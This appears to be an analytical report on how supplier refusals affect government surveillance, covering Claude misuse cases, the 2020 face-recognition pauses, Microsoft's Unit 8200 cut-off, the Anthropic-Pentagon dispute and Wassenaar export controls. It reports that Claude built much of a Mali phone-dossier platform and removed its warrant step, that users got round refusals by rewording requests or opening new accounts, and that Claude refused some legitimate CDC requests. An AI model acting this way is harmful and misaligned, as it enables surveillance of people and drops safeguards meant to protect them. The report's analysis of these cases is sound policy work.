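Users who choose a Chinese supplier may still end up using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A user probably affiliated with the Chinese military asked what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi model whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Engineers building a case-management system for a city police force thought they were using DeepSeek, and had made a tool that compared people's movements with police records.

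These two customers are weak evidence that Chinese models are good enough for surveillance, because Claude may have done the work that satisfied them. For the same reason, a police force's contract with a Chinese AI company is weaker evidence than it seems of which model the force depends on. This uncertainty doesn't arise when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own computers.

Sabin also notes that all of Anthropic's surveillance cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and concludes that governments didn't need the most powerful ones. The tests of older models support that conclusion better than the cases do. Anthropic disrupted these operations between January and July 2026, and the public could not use Fable until June, so most of the users could not have chosen it.

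### Users who leave no trace

Nearly every user in these accounts carried on after a refusal, but the accounts can't show how often refusals stop people. A provider learns what a user did next only if the user comes back, boasts about the project or leaves evidence of it in public, so the accounts leave out both people who gave up and people who quietly installed an open model.

Suppose a provider refuses 100 surveillance users. Forty abandon the project and 35 move to a downloaded model for good. The other 25 reword their requests, open new accounts or later mention that the work went ahead. The provider can follow only those 25, all of whom continued, so refusal appears to have failed every time, even though it stopped 40 of the 100 users. Open models also appear to have played little part, although 35 of the 60 users who continued had moved to one.

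The missing cases therefore make refusals look less effective than they are and hide much of the displacement to open models. Readers can't correct for either error because the published reports don't include how many users were refused, how many returned, or how many never did anything else suspicious.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic picks the most notable ones, while OpenAI calls its October 2025 cases a "limited snapshot" and says they appeared to involve individual use rather than adoption by institutions. A state agency with a budget and a determined operator is more notable than a private investigator who gives up after one refusal, and is also more likely to find a way around a refusal.

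Most of the published surveillance cases come from China and Iran, where neither company offers its service. These users had already hidden their location to gain access, so they were unusually willing to evade rules. An American police force with a contract, a legal department and a procurement process might react differently to a refusal.

Some of what the operators wrote is probably untrue as well. Officials exaggerate in reports to their superiors, and the user behind the Takaichi campaign claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations. OpenAI did find independent traces of some of the claimed activity. For example, the user described spreading a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a rumour in 2023. But public traces can confirm only public acts, not which model a police office used to profile someone.

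The cases show that some determined users continue within days or weeks, and that some surveillance developers planned from the start to run their tools on open models. But they can't show what share of refused users continue, which is needed to estimate the effect of a refusal.

### What the providers learned and what they gave away

The public knows about these operations only through the logs the companies kept while they still served these users. Whether that benefit justified helping the users depends on what they used the model for.

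OpenAI gained useful information from the user who planned the Takaichi campaign. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan but edited the user's status reports, which did little for the operation beyond improving its prose. OpenAI learned of more than 100 tactics for harassing critics. Operators had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident, and had forged documents from a US county court to try to get a social media account removed. If OpenAI had banned the user right after the first refusal, it would not have seen the status report that revealed the campaign.

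Such discoveries often seem to come from paperwork. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. The operators had mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

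The case of the consultant in Mali was much worse. Claude did most of the engineering for a platform that can produce a dossier on the owner of any phone number. At the consultant's request, it also removed the step that asked for a warrant. Anthropic discovered and published this, but the platform still works. The same is true of a Firefox extension that an Iranian unit built with Claude's help, disguised as a guide to prayer times and used to harvest people's identities from social networks. The extension was already in use when Anthropic banned the accounts.

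Anthropic caught the surveillance vendor S2T at an earlier stage, while S2T's system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf was still a pilot. Anthropic found no evidence that the system's later stages, such as breaking into people's devices, had been used on real targets. In this case, Anthropic learned about the product and may also have prevented some of the harm.

How much harm Claude added in Mali depends on what the consultant would have done without it. If an open model could have written the software just as quickly, Claude added little harm, and the public learned of a system that would otherwise have stayed secret. If the work would have taken several months longer, people in Mali came under mass interception several months sooner because of Claude. The second seems more likely, because building a national platform is a long and difficult programming job, and open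 models were still some months behind in general ability in early 2026.

A provider can keep much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by refusing to build surveillance tools while continuing to monitor a user who only wants documents edited. This works only if the provider recognises the engineering work early, which Anthropic's safeguards often failed to do in the Iranian cases.

What a provider learns helps the people under surveillance only if someone acts on it. Anthropic contacted victims in some of its hacking cases. For the surveillance cases, it says it shared information with authorities and industry partners but does not mention warning the targets. A warning from an American company might itself have endangered the ten private citizens whom a Chinese police academic had singled out with Claude's help.

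## What happened when suppliers refused a government

Providers usually can't track users after banning them. It is easier to follow what a government with a contract does next, because officials, courts and journalists report what replaced the supplier. Since 2020, large technology companies have refused face recognition to US police, cloud services to an Israeli intelligence unit, and two uses of Claude to the Pentagon.

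### Face recognition for US police

In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, three companies announced limits on their face recognition products within four days. IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its Rekognition service, which it extended indefinitely in May 2021. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until Congress had regulated it, and said it had never done so.

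Microsoft therefore gave up future sales rather than existing ones. Amazon did have some police customers, and the best known, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, suspended its face recognition programme.

Most police forces didn't need to replace the suppliers that refused, because they bought from specialists such as NEC and Idemia. Detroit's police, for example, used a DataWorks Plus product built on algorithms from NEC and Rank One. There were many suppliers to choose from, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers in 2019.

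Clearview AI, a New York start-up, sold police a search of billions of photographs copied from social media and other websites. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told the BBC in March 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches. The 2020 refusals probably explain little of this reported use, because Clearview had already claimed more than 600 law enforcement users in January 2020 and Amazon had never offered police a comparable collection of photographs.

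In 2021, ten of 24 federal agencies surveyed by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, said they planned to expand their use of face recognition by 2023.

Amazon had said it hoped a year would give Congress time to write rules. Congress passed none, but some cities and states did. Portland, Oregon, banned its own agencies from using the technology in September 2020, and Maine restricted nearly all government use in 2021. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to the state's police for five years.

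The companies' positions have since diverged. In 2024, Microsoft changed the terms of its Azure OpenAI service to forbid face recognition by or for US police departments. The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported in 2023 that IBM had won a £54.7 million British government contract for a biometrics platform that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise, which covered only general-purpose software. After the Justice Department disclosed in 2024 that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, Amazon similarly said that its pause applied to comparing faces in criminal investigations. Such narrow promises let a company keep selling to the same customers for related purposes.

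### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025, Microsoft had a service it could withdraw from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, which was using the company's Azure cloud to store and analyse phone calls intercepted in Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed the system on 6 August. Their sources said the unit had turned to Microsoft because military servers lacked the storage and computing power to handle the calls of an entire population.

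Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. The unit reportedly moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August report, without waiting for the result, and sources expected it to go to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Microsoft disabled some of the services on 25 September, seven weeks after the report.

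Estimates of the data's size differ. According to leaked documents cited in the August investigation, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands by July. The Guardian reported in September, according to Ynetnews, that the surveillance data took up as much as 8,000 terabytes. The larger figure may include other military files. Microsoft gave no size in its statement but confirmed that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services.

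Either amount could plausibly have moved that fast. At 100 gigabits per second, a rate that large data centres can sustain, copying 8,000 terabytes would take about seven and a half days and copying 11,500 would take about eleven. The data had reportedly left Microsoft's servers by the time of the cut-off, so the news reports did more than the cut-off to get the calls removed.

The cut-off still took away some AI services, but it is unclear how much that hurt the unit. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military (SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*). The official had an obvious reason to say so, but Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired after protests against its work for Israel, also thought the effect was limited, because Microsoft had disabled only a small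 part of its services to one unit. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision but noted that Microsoft still supplied the defence ministry with other products.

Microsoft also knew less about what its customer was doing than one might expect of a cloud host. In May 2025, an internal review found "no evidence" that Israel had used Azure to target or harm people. A second review found breaches of Microsoft's terms, but only after the August report. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records, such as invoices and emails, and not the ministry's content. A host that doesn't inspect a customer's data may have to rely on press reports to learn of surveillance, even though the data is on its own machines.

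The move to Amazon, if it happened, may have made a later refusal harder. Israel already had a large cloud contract, Project Nimbus, with Amazon and Google. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids both companies from cutting off Israeli agencies, even if the agencies break the companies' usual rules. A government that has lost one supplier has good reason to ask the next for such a clause.

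### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon tried to obtain a comparable guarantee from its AI suppliers before any of them had cut it off. In autumn 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI portal for military and civilian staff, it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Both bans had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude from the start.

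Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

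Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and similar departments six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. In March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic had refused two uses but was willing to continue with everything else. The government ended the rest of the relationship, so its ban caused the cost and delay of replacing Claude for work Anthropic allowed.

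### Should a supplier limit lawful operations?

The Pentagon's main objection was that suppliers should not decide how the military uses AI. In its view, Congress and the courts determine what the military may do, and elected leaders choose among the lawful options. If a supplier adds its own limits, unelected executives gain a say in military operations. The government would also struggle to plan around a different set of private rules for each model it buys. In January, Hegseth had therefore ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

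Officials also gave practical reasons. One told Axios that the two forbidden categories had unclear boundaries, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use separately or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation might not have time to call.

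The government's last argument concerned trust: outsiders can't read a model's values from its weights, so a company could train its own moral views into the next version without telling the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the government on similar grounds. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that an essential supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

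Anthropic argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because legislators had written surveillance law before AI could carry out surveillance. The Pentagon can already collect information from social media posts to concealed-carry permits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Amodei worried most about such records being linked. He also told Michael that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

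Anthropic denied seeking a veto over military operations. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also gave evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it, so they had a chance to find hidden biases.

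The surveillance dispute depends on how much domestic monitoring the law allows. If the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic's ban only forces the Pentagon to argue over borderline cases. But if some forms are legal, as Anthropic believed, the ban blocks surveillance the government is entitled to conduct, and the objection to private control is stronger. Seventeen former national security officials told an appeals court that the Pentagon had not explained why it should have this capability or how it could use it lawfully (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

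The government's arguments are a good reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately, because disputes under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished it for criticising the government and had given it no chance to respond first. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, which he was unlikely to write to someone he suspected of sabotage. Lin set aside the designation she was reviewing and also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court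 upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government supply chains (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

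The courts disagreed about the government's motive, but their findings about the technology can both be true, since a model that nobody can alter remotely may still refuse a request because of its training. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had it. The appeals court noted that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one such case, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

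On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. A victory would help the company's other business with contractors, but it would not force the Pentagon to use Claude again. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

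### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI on the day of the ban, but it needed about seven months to stop using Claude. On 17 March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that operations in Iran could not start switching for more than a month (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

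Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, 220 days after the ban. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because so many systems contained the model, according to a Korean account of the BBC's story (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026).

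The military kept using Claude for much of those seven months. Claude was part of Maven, a Palantir system that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. McNamee, citing accounts in The Washington Post, reported that the US continued to use Claude in the Iran campaign while waiting for a replacement. The switch therefore took seven months, but the military did not go without a model for all that time.

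Most of the delay came from security reviews and integration. Engineers had to remove Claude from one system at a time, and each replacement needed approval before it could touch classified data. Kahn, an expert quoted in Scientific American, says that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months." Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret facility clearance.

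Unclassified work was not much quicker. OpenAI had expected to launch ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). It launched on 31 August, after what Tucker describes as months of security testing (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). xAI's Grok joined the same day. Google's Gemini was already there, so users had an alternative throughout (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

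Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. But blocking a tool is easier than replacing it, and these agencies had not built Claude into a system used to fight a war.

### Whether the replacements were as good

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had not affected operations. He said the replacements included models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Both men had reasons to play down the loss of Claude. Michael had written the memo justifying the ban, and Palantir profits from customers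 who want to switch models easily.

One official said that with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether Claude is a better model than its replacements.

The government had just called Anthropic a security risk, but it made an exception for an ability that other suppliers could not match. In April, less than two months after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Officials also discussed further cooperation with the company.

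The dispute also left the Pentagon less dependent on any one company. Michael called its reliance on a single model a mistake, and people who build applications on Palantir's software can now choose from several. Smaller defence companies benefited too. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals had begun calling them. If OpenAI refused a use next year, the Pentagon could probably move the work to another model in much less than seven months, because others are already approved and connected.

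### What the new suppliers allow

OpenAI's first agreement drew protests from users and its own employees. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that it had been "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added the ban on intentional domestic surveillance quoted earlier. The amended text also covers tracking Americans with personal data bought from companies, a substantial addition because agencies commonly buy data to avoid needing a warrant. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have improved a competitor's contract by drawing attention to terms that few people would otherwise have read.

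EFF, a digital rights group, thinks the wording leaves too much room. The ban applies "consistent with applicable laws", and the US government has long interpreted those laws to permit very broad collection. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room, because agencies collect Americans' messages when they intercept foreigners' communications and have for years called this collection incidental. Another clause bars "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information but doesn't specify what constraints would be enough.

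Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, defended the agreement in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He thought critics paid too much attention to the contract's language and too little to how the company would enforce it. The agreement excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, for the time being, and did not cover domestic agencies such as the FBI. Barak argued that OpenAI's safeguards needn't be perfect to stop mass surveillance, because surveillance on that scale involves so many requests.

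A calculation supports him. If a filter had an independent 1% chance of catching each forbidden request, the probability that a thousand would all get through would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. But the requests in a bulk job may be nearly identical, so a filter that misses one could miss them all. Detection also helps little if the Pentagon considers the collection incidental, because OpenAI then has no clear breach to act on.

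Anthropic's ban was worded more firmly than OpenAI's but was harder to check, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores recorded by the version of Claude made for national security users. Lin described the restrictions as purely contractual. The Pentagon then moved to OpenAI, which may be able to see more of how its models are used. It is hard to say which arrangement protects Americans more without knowing what OpenAI's staff can see on classified systems.

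The other replacements probably offer less protection than either. A former employee says Google signed without restrictions on mass AI surveillance. xAI's contract presumably contains the "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth required it in all such contracts. When the Pentagon runs Nemotron on its own servers, Nvidia cannot monitor it. An office that found OpenAI's terms inconvenient could choose one of these models instead.

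None of this shows that the Pentagon has used any model for mass surveillance of Americans, or that it planned to, so the refusal's effect on surveillance is unknown. At most, the refusal left the Pentagon without a classified model for that purpose for some months, until one with looser terms was ready.

### What was scarce

The delays differed because the customers needed different things from their suppliers.

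| Customer | Hardest thing to replace | Replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US police, 2020 | Nothing, for most forces | Specialist vendors they already used | None for most |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Storage and computing on a very large scale | Reportedly Amazon | Data moved within days, before the cut-off |
| Pentagon, 2026 | Security approval and integration | OpenAI, Google, xAI and some open-weight models | About seven months, with Claude still running for much of it |

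A lack of capable models rarely held agencies back. The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had been training its own Arabic language model on intercepted conversations. Open-weight models could also do much of the transcription and translation. But the unit would still have needed somewhere to store thousands of terabytes of calls. A cloud company's refusal can therefore matter to an agency that a model developer's refusal would hardly affect, provided that no other cloud company will take the data.

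The need for staff with security clearances also constrained the Pentagon. OpenAI supplies its own, while an agency that downloads a model must find them itself or pay a contractor such as Palantir. An open-weight model also has to pass the same security reviews as a closed one.

In all three cases, how long the refusal delayed the government depended more on other commercial suppliers than on open-weight models. The police already had other suppliers, Unit 8200 apparently had a second cloud company available, and OpenAI was ready to sign with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Open-weight models appear only in the Pentagon's case, as part of a mix of mostly closed models.

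The restrictions would have mattered more if OpenAI, Google and xAI had joined Anthropic in refusing. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind the closed frontier in December. If the lag was similar in October, the Pentagon could have had an open model by then that was roughly as capable as April's best closed models, which were newer than the Claude models it was using in February. A joint refusal would still have delayed the Pentagon, because engineers can't finish testing and installing a model before it exists, and would have left it with a weaker model than the newest closed ones. But the extra delay might have been only a few months, since replacing Claude took seven months even with willing suppliers.

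## What the Wassenaar controls and export licensing achieved

Competing suppliers find it hard to act together to refuse a customer. An export control can compel every company in a country to refuse, and governments have applied such controls to a growing list of surveillance tools since 2012. The history of these controls shows how long governments take to agree on one, and what buyers and sellers do when other countries don't enforce it.

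### How members agree, and who is outside

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members change its control lists only by consensus, so any one of them can block a new entry. But each state licenses its own companies' exports, and no member can veto another's, according to testimony published as the Helsinki Commission's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016).

*Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) explains that Wassenaar members tell each other when they refuse to license a dual-use export to a country outside the arrangement. But a refusal doesn't bind the other members. If Japan turns down a sale to a foreign police force, Turkey may still let a Turkish company make it. States also differ in how much evidence they need to refuse a licence and how willing they are to refuse one at all.

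The Wassenaar Arrangement recommends that states selling conventional weapons consider whether the buyer might use them for human rights abuses, but it has no such recommendation for dual-use items, the category that includes spyware. A government can therefore follow the rules and still license spyware for a state that jails journalists.

China and Israel are the most important surveillance suppliers outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Israel applies the dual-use list anyway, and about twenty other non-members, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, apply the EU's version. China has its own export control law.

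Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 188 companies in 31 states that make spyware and other tools for covertly monitoring communications. About half are in Europe. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, report that 43 states have promised to use export controls against sales that might enable abuses, and that 68% of the companies are based in those states, which leaves about 60 elsewhere. The count gives a small maker of interception equipment the same weight as a leading spyware vendor, so it doesn't show what share of sales the promise covers.

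Russia is a member, so consensus on new entries is unlikely for now. SIPRI has warned that divisions within the group could stop it from adding another surveillance tool to the list. In 2024 the European Commission proposed that the EU control items on its own when the international groups fail to agree. Kim (2021) had already argued that the arrangement was losing importance as the United States, China and the EU each took its own approach.

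### What the 2013 entries cover

When Arab governments fell in 2011, their archives showed which Western companies had supplied their security services. The French company Amesys had sold Muammar Gaddafi's Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic. In Bahrain, activists received emails carrying FinSpy, spyware from the British-German group Gamma. Existing export controls did not cover some of these technologies.

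Britain and France had both drawn criticism for allowing such exports. Britain proposed a new entry covering intrusion software, and France proposed one covering systems for monitoring internet networks. The members adopted both in December 2013.

The arrangement defines intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. Spyware does all of this. The entry requires a licence for the systems that create, deliver and command intrusion software, such as the server from which a police force infects a phone and the console on which an officer reads the stolen messages. It doesn't require one for the intrusion software itself.

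If the entry had covered the program on the victim's phone, someone with an infected phone could have broken export law by taking it abroad. A researcher who discovered the program might also have needed a licence to send a copy to an antivirus company in another country. Governments usually buy the whole system, so a control on the server and console still covers the sale. Most of the later trouble came from another part of the entry, which covers "technology", meaning technical knowledge, for developing intrusion software.

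The French entry is narrower. It applies only to a system that can do all of the following on a very large network, such as a country's internet backbone:

- analyse traffic closely enough to recognise the content of particular applications
- extract and index messages and the data about them
- search the results by personal details such as a name or email address
- map a person's or group's contacts

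Kim notes that the entry also exempts systems designed for marketing or for managing network quality. Equipment that inspects and blocks traffic without mapping anyone's contacts, such as some products from the network company Sandvine, can fall outside the entry.

A general-purpose language model fits neither entry, because it doesn't break into phones or tap networks. The Wassenaar lists also exempt software that anyone may pass on without restriction, which probably covers many open-weight models. An agency that already has intercepted messages can therefore use a model to read them without these entries restricting the agency or the supplier.

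### From agreement to US enforcement

Security researchers objected that the intrusion software entry covered ordinary defensive work. Researchers often prove that a flaw is dangerous by writing code that exploits it, and such code can meet the definition of intrusion software. Companies also test their own networks with tools that generate attacks. Explaining to a foreign colleague how an attack works could count as exporting technology, and an international company might need a licence for a conversation between two of its own offices.

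The US government usually puts Wassenaar changes into law in about six months, but it didn't publish even a proposal for the 2013 changes until May 2015. The proposal went further than the 2013 text and would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. The government also planned to refuse exports by default in some cases, and its proposal specifically mentioned zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Researchers look for such flaws to report them, and many companies pay for the reports.

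Google, Cisco and Symantec opposed the proposal, and even some groups that had campaigned for controls on surveillance exports worried about its effect on research. That autumn HP withdrew from running a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. Japan had adopted the 2013 text, not the American proposal, so the researchers' fears extended beyond one badly drafted American rule.

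In March 2016 the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced that the United States would ask the other members to delete the control on technology. The members, most of which had already put the control into law, did not delete it. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt information exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the control on systems that operate or communicate with intrusion software, so that it covered only systems for "command and control" of that software.

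The Commerce Department published a new rule in October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022. It includes a broad exception that lets companies make many exports without applying for a licence, with tighter limits on sales to governments in countries such as China and Russia. The United States took eight years and three months to start enforcing an entry it had agreed to in December 2013, while the EU took about one year.

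The American delay probably let through few sales of spyware, because the best-known vendors were in Italy, Germany and Israel, and older US controls on encryption already applied to some products. A similar delay would matter far more for AI, where an open model matches the best closed ones after about six months. If officials took eight years to agree on how to define a dangerous model, the models they had in mind would be long obsolete by the time they finished.

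### The EU's rule for unlisted tools

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which took its present form in September 2021, makes the Wassenaar entries directly binding in all 27 member states. When the buyer of a dual-use item is an army, a police force or a similar body, member states must also consider the human rights record of the buyer's country. They must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the item for internal repression.

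Article 5 of the regulation is a catch-all control, which means it covers surveillance items that are not on any list. It applies to products made specifically for watching people in secret, including by collecting or "analysing" data from phones and computer networks. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities say that such a product may be intended for repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must report it to the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

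The word "analysing" could bring some AI products within the rule. If a European company built a system around an open-weight model to secretly profile dissidents from their messages, officials could require a licence to export it, even though no control list mentions language models. The rule probably wouldn't cover the model alone, because its developer did not specially design it for surveillance. A foreign agency with a few engineers could download the same model and build the system itself.

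The Commission and the European Parliament originally wanted stronger controls, including a separate EU list of surveillance items, according to SIPRI. SIPRI later noted that member states have made only limited use of the weaker provision that was adopted. One likely reason is that it relies heavily on exporters to investigate their own customers and report what they find, which may lose them the sale. The Commission published guidelines on how to do this in October 2024, three years after the regulation took effect. Human Rights Watch considers the safeguards insufficient and has called for better monitoring and more openness about licences, according to Gulan Media's *Human Rights Watch Report Warns of Serious Flaws in EU Surveillance Technology*.

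### Licences granted and refused

The latest figures, for 2024, come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Those for 2021 and 2022 come from its earlier report of the same title (2025). The last column is calculated from the numbers granted and refused.

| Year | Applications | Granted | Refused | Refused, as a share of decisions |
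|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not given | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 288 | 224 | 37 | 14% |
| 2023 | Not given | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 320 | 293 | 13 | 4% |

The 2024 applications were for exports to 71 destinations. Most applications (233) were for telecommunications interception systems, and another 46 were for communications monitoring software. Only 18 were for intrusion software, so the totals are weak evidence about spyware.

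European governments approve nearly all the surveillance exports that companies ask them to license, and the share they refuse has fallen from 14% to 4%. The Commission changed its method for the 2022 data and warns against comparing them closely with earlier years, but the fall came after that change. Officials still seem to refuse surveillance items more often than other dual-use goods, for which they reported 487 refusals in 2024 against 18,549 individual licences, or about 2.6% of the total.

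A falling refusal rate could mean that officials have become more lenient, or that companies have learned which applications will fail and stopped submitting them. Suppose two countries each receive 25 applications and refuse one. Officials in the first have already persuaded exporters to drop forty dangerous deals, while officials in the second approve almost anything. Both countries report a refusal rate of 4%, though the first has prevented far more deals.

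The totals also count each licence once, whether it covers a spare part or a system for monitoring a whole country. They don't identify the buyers or show how buyers used what they received. The statistics would look the same whether a refused buyer gave up, waited a year or bought from a company in Israel. A refusal shows only that one sale didn't go ahead under that licence, which leaves the substitute and the length of the delay in the formula for harm averted unknown.

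Sales without a licence don't appear either. Some are legal because the product falls just short of the technical definitions. Bromley and Brockmann cite reports of such exports of digital forensics tools, which extract data from seized phones. Others are possible because a vendor can keep spyware on its own servers and let a foreign police force log in. States disagree about how export controls apply to such services, according to SIPRI's discussion of cloud-hosted surveillance software.

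Bromley and Maletta nevertheless conclude that export controls and sanctions have produced significant results. Licensing creates records of who sells what to whom, lets governments attach conditions, and makes it possible to prosecute companies that evade it. Most of these benefits concern oversight, so finding out whether a control stopped any surveillance requires following particular companies and their customers.

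### Hacking Team loses its global licence

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments a system for taking data from phones and computers. In autumn 2014 the Italian government froze its exports over human rights concerns, but the company lobbied officials and was soon selling again. After the 2013 Wassenaar entries became EU law, Italy gave it a global licence, which covers many destinations at once. A Symantec executive, quoted in the Helsinki Commission testimony, complained that the licence let Hacking Team sell to many of the countries that the Wassenaar entry was meant to stop from getting such tools.

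In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files, which showed that it had dealt with security agencies in more than 20 countries, including Sudan. On 31 March 2016 the Italian economic development ministry withdrew the global licence, which had reportedly covered 46 countries. The company could still sell within the EU, but it had to apply for a separate licence for each customer elsewhere, which made those exports slower and easier to refuse.

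The spyware remained in use. In 2018 the security company ESET reported finding new versions in 14 countries, the latest dating from October 2017, about a year and a half after the ministry's decision. This doesn't prove that the company broke the law, because some of the users may have been in the EU, had individual licences or been receiving updates under old contracts.

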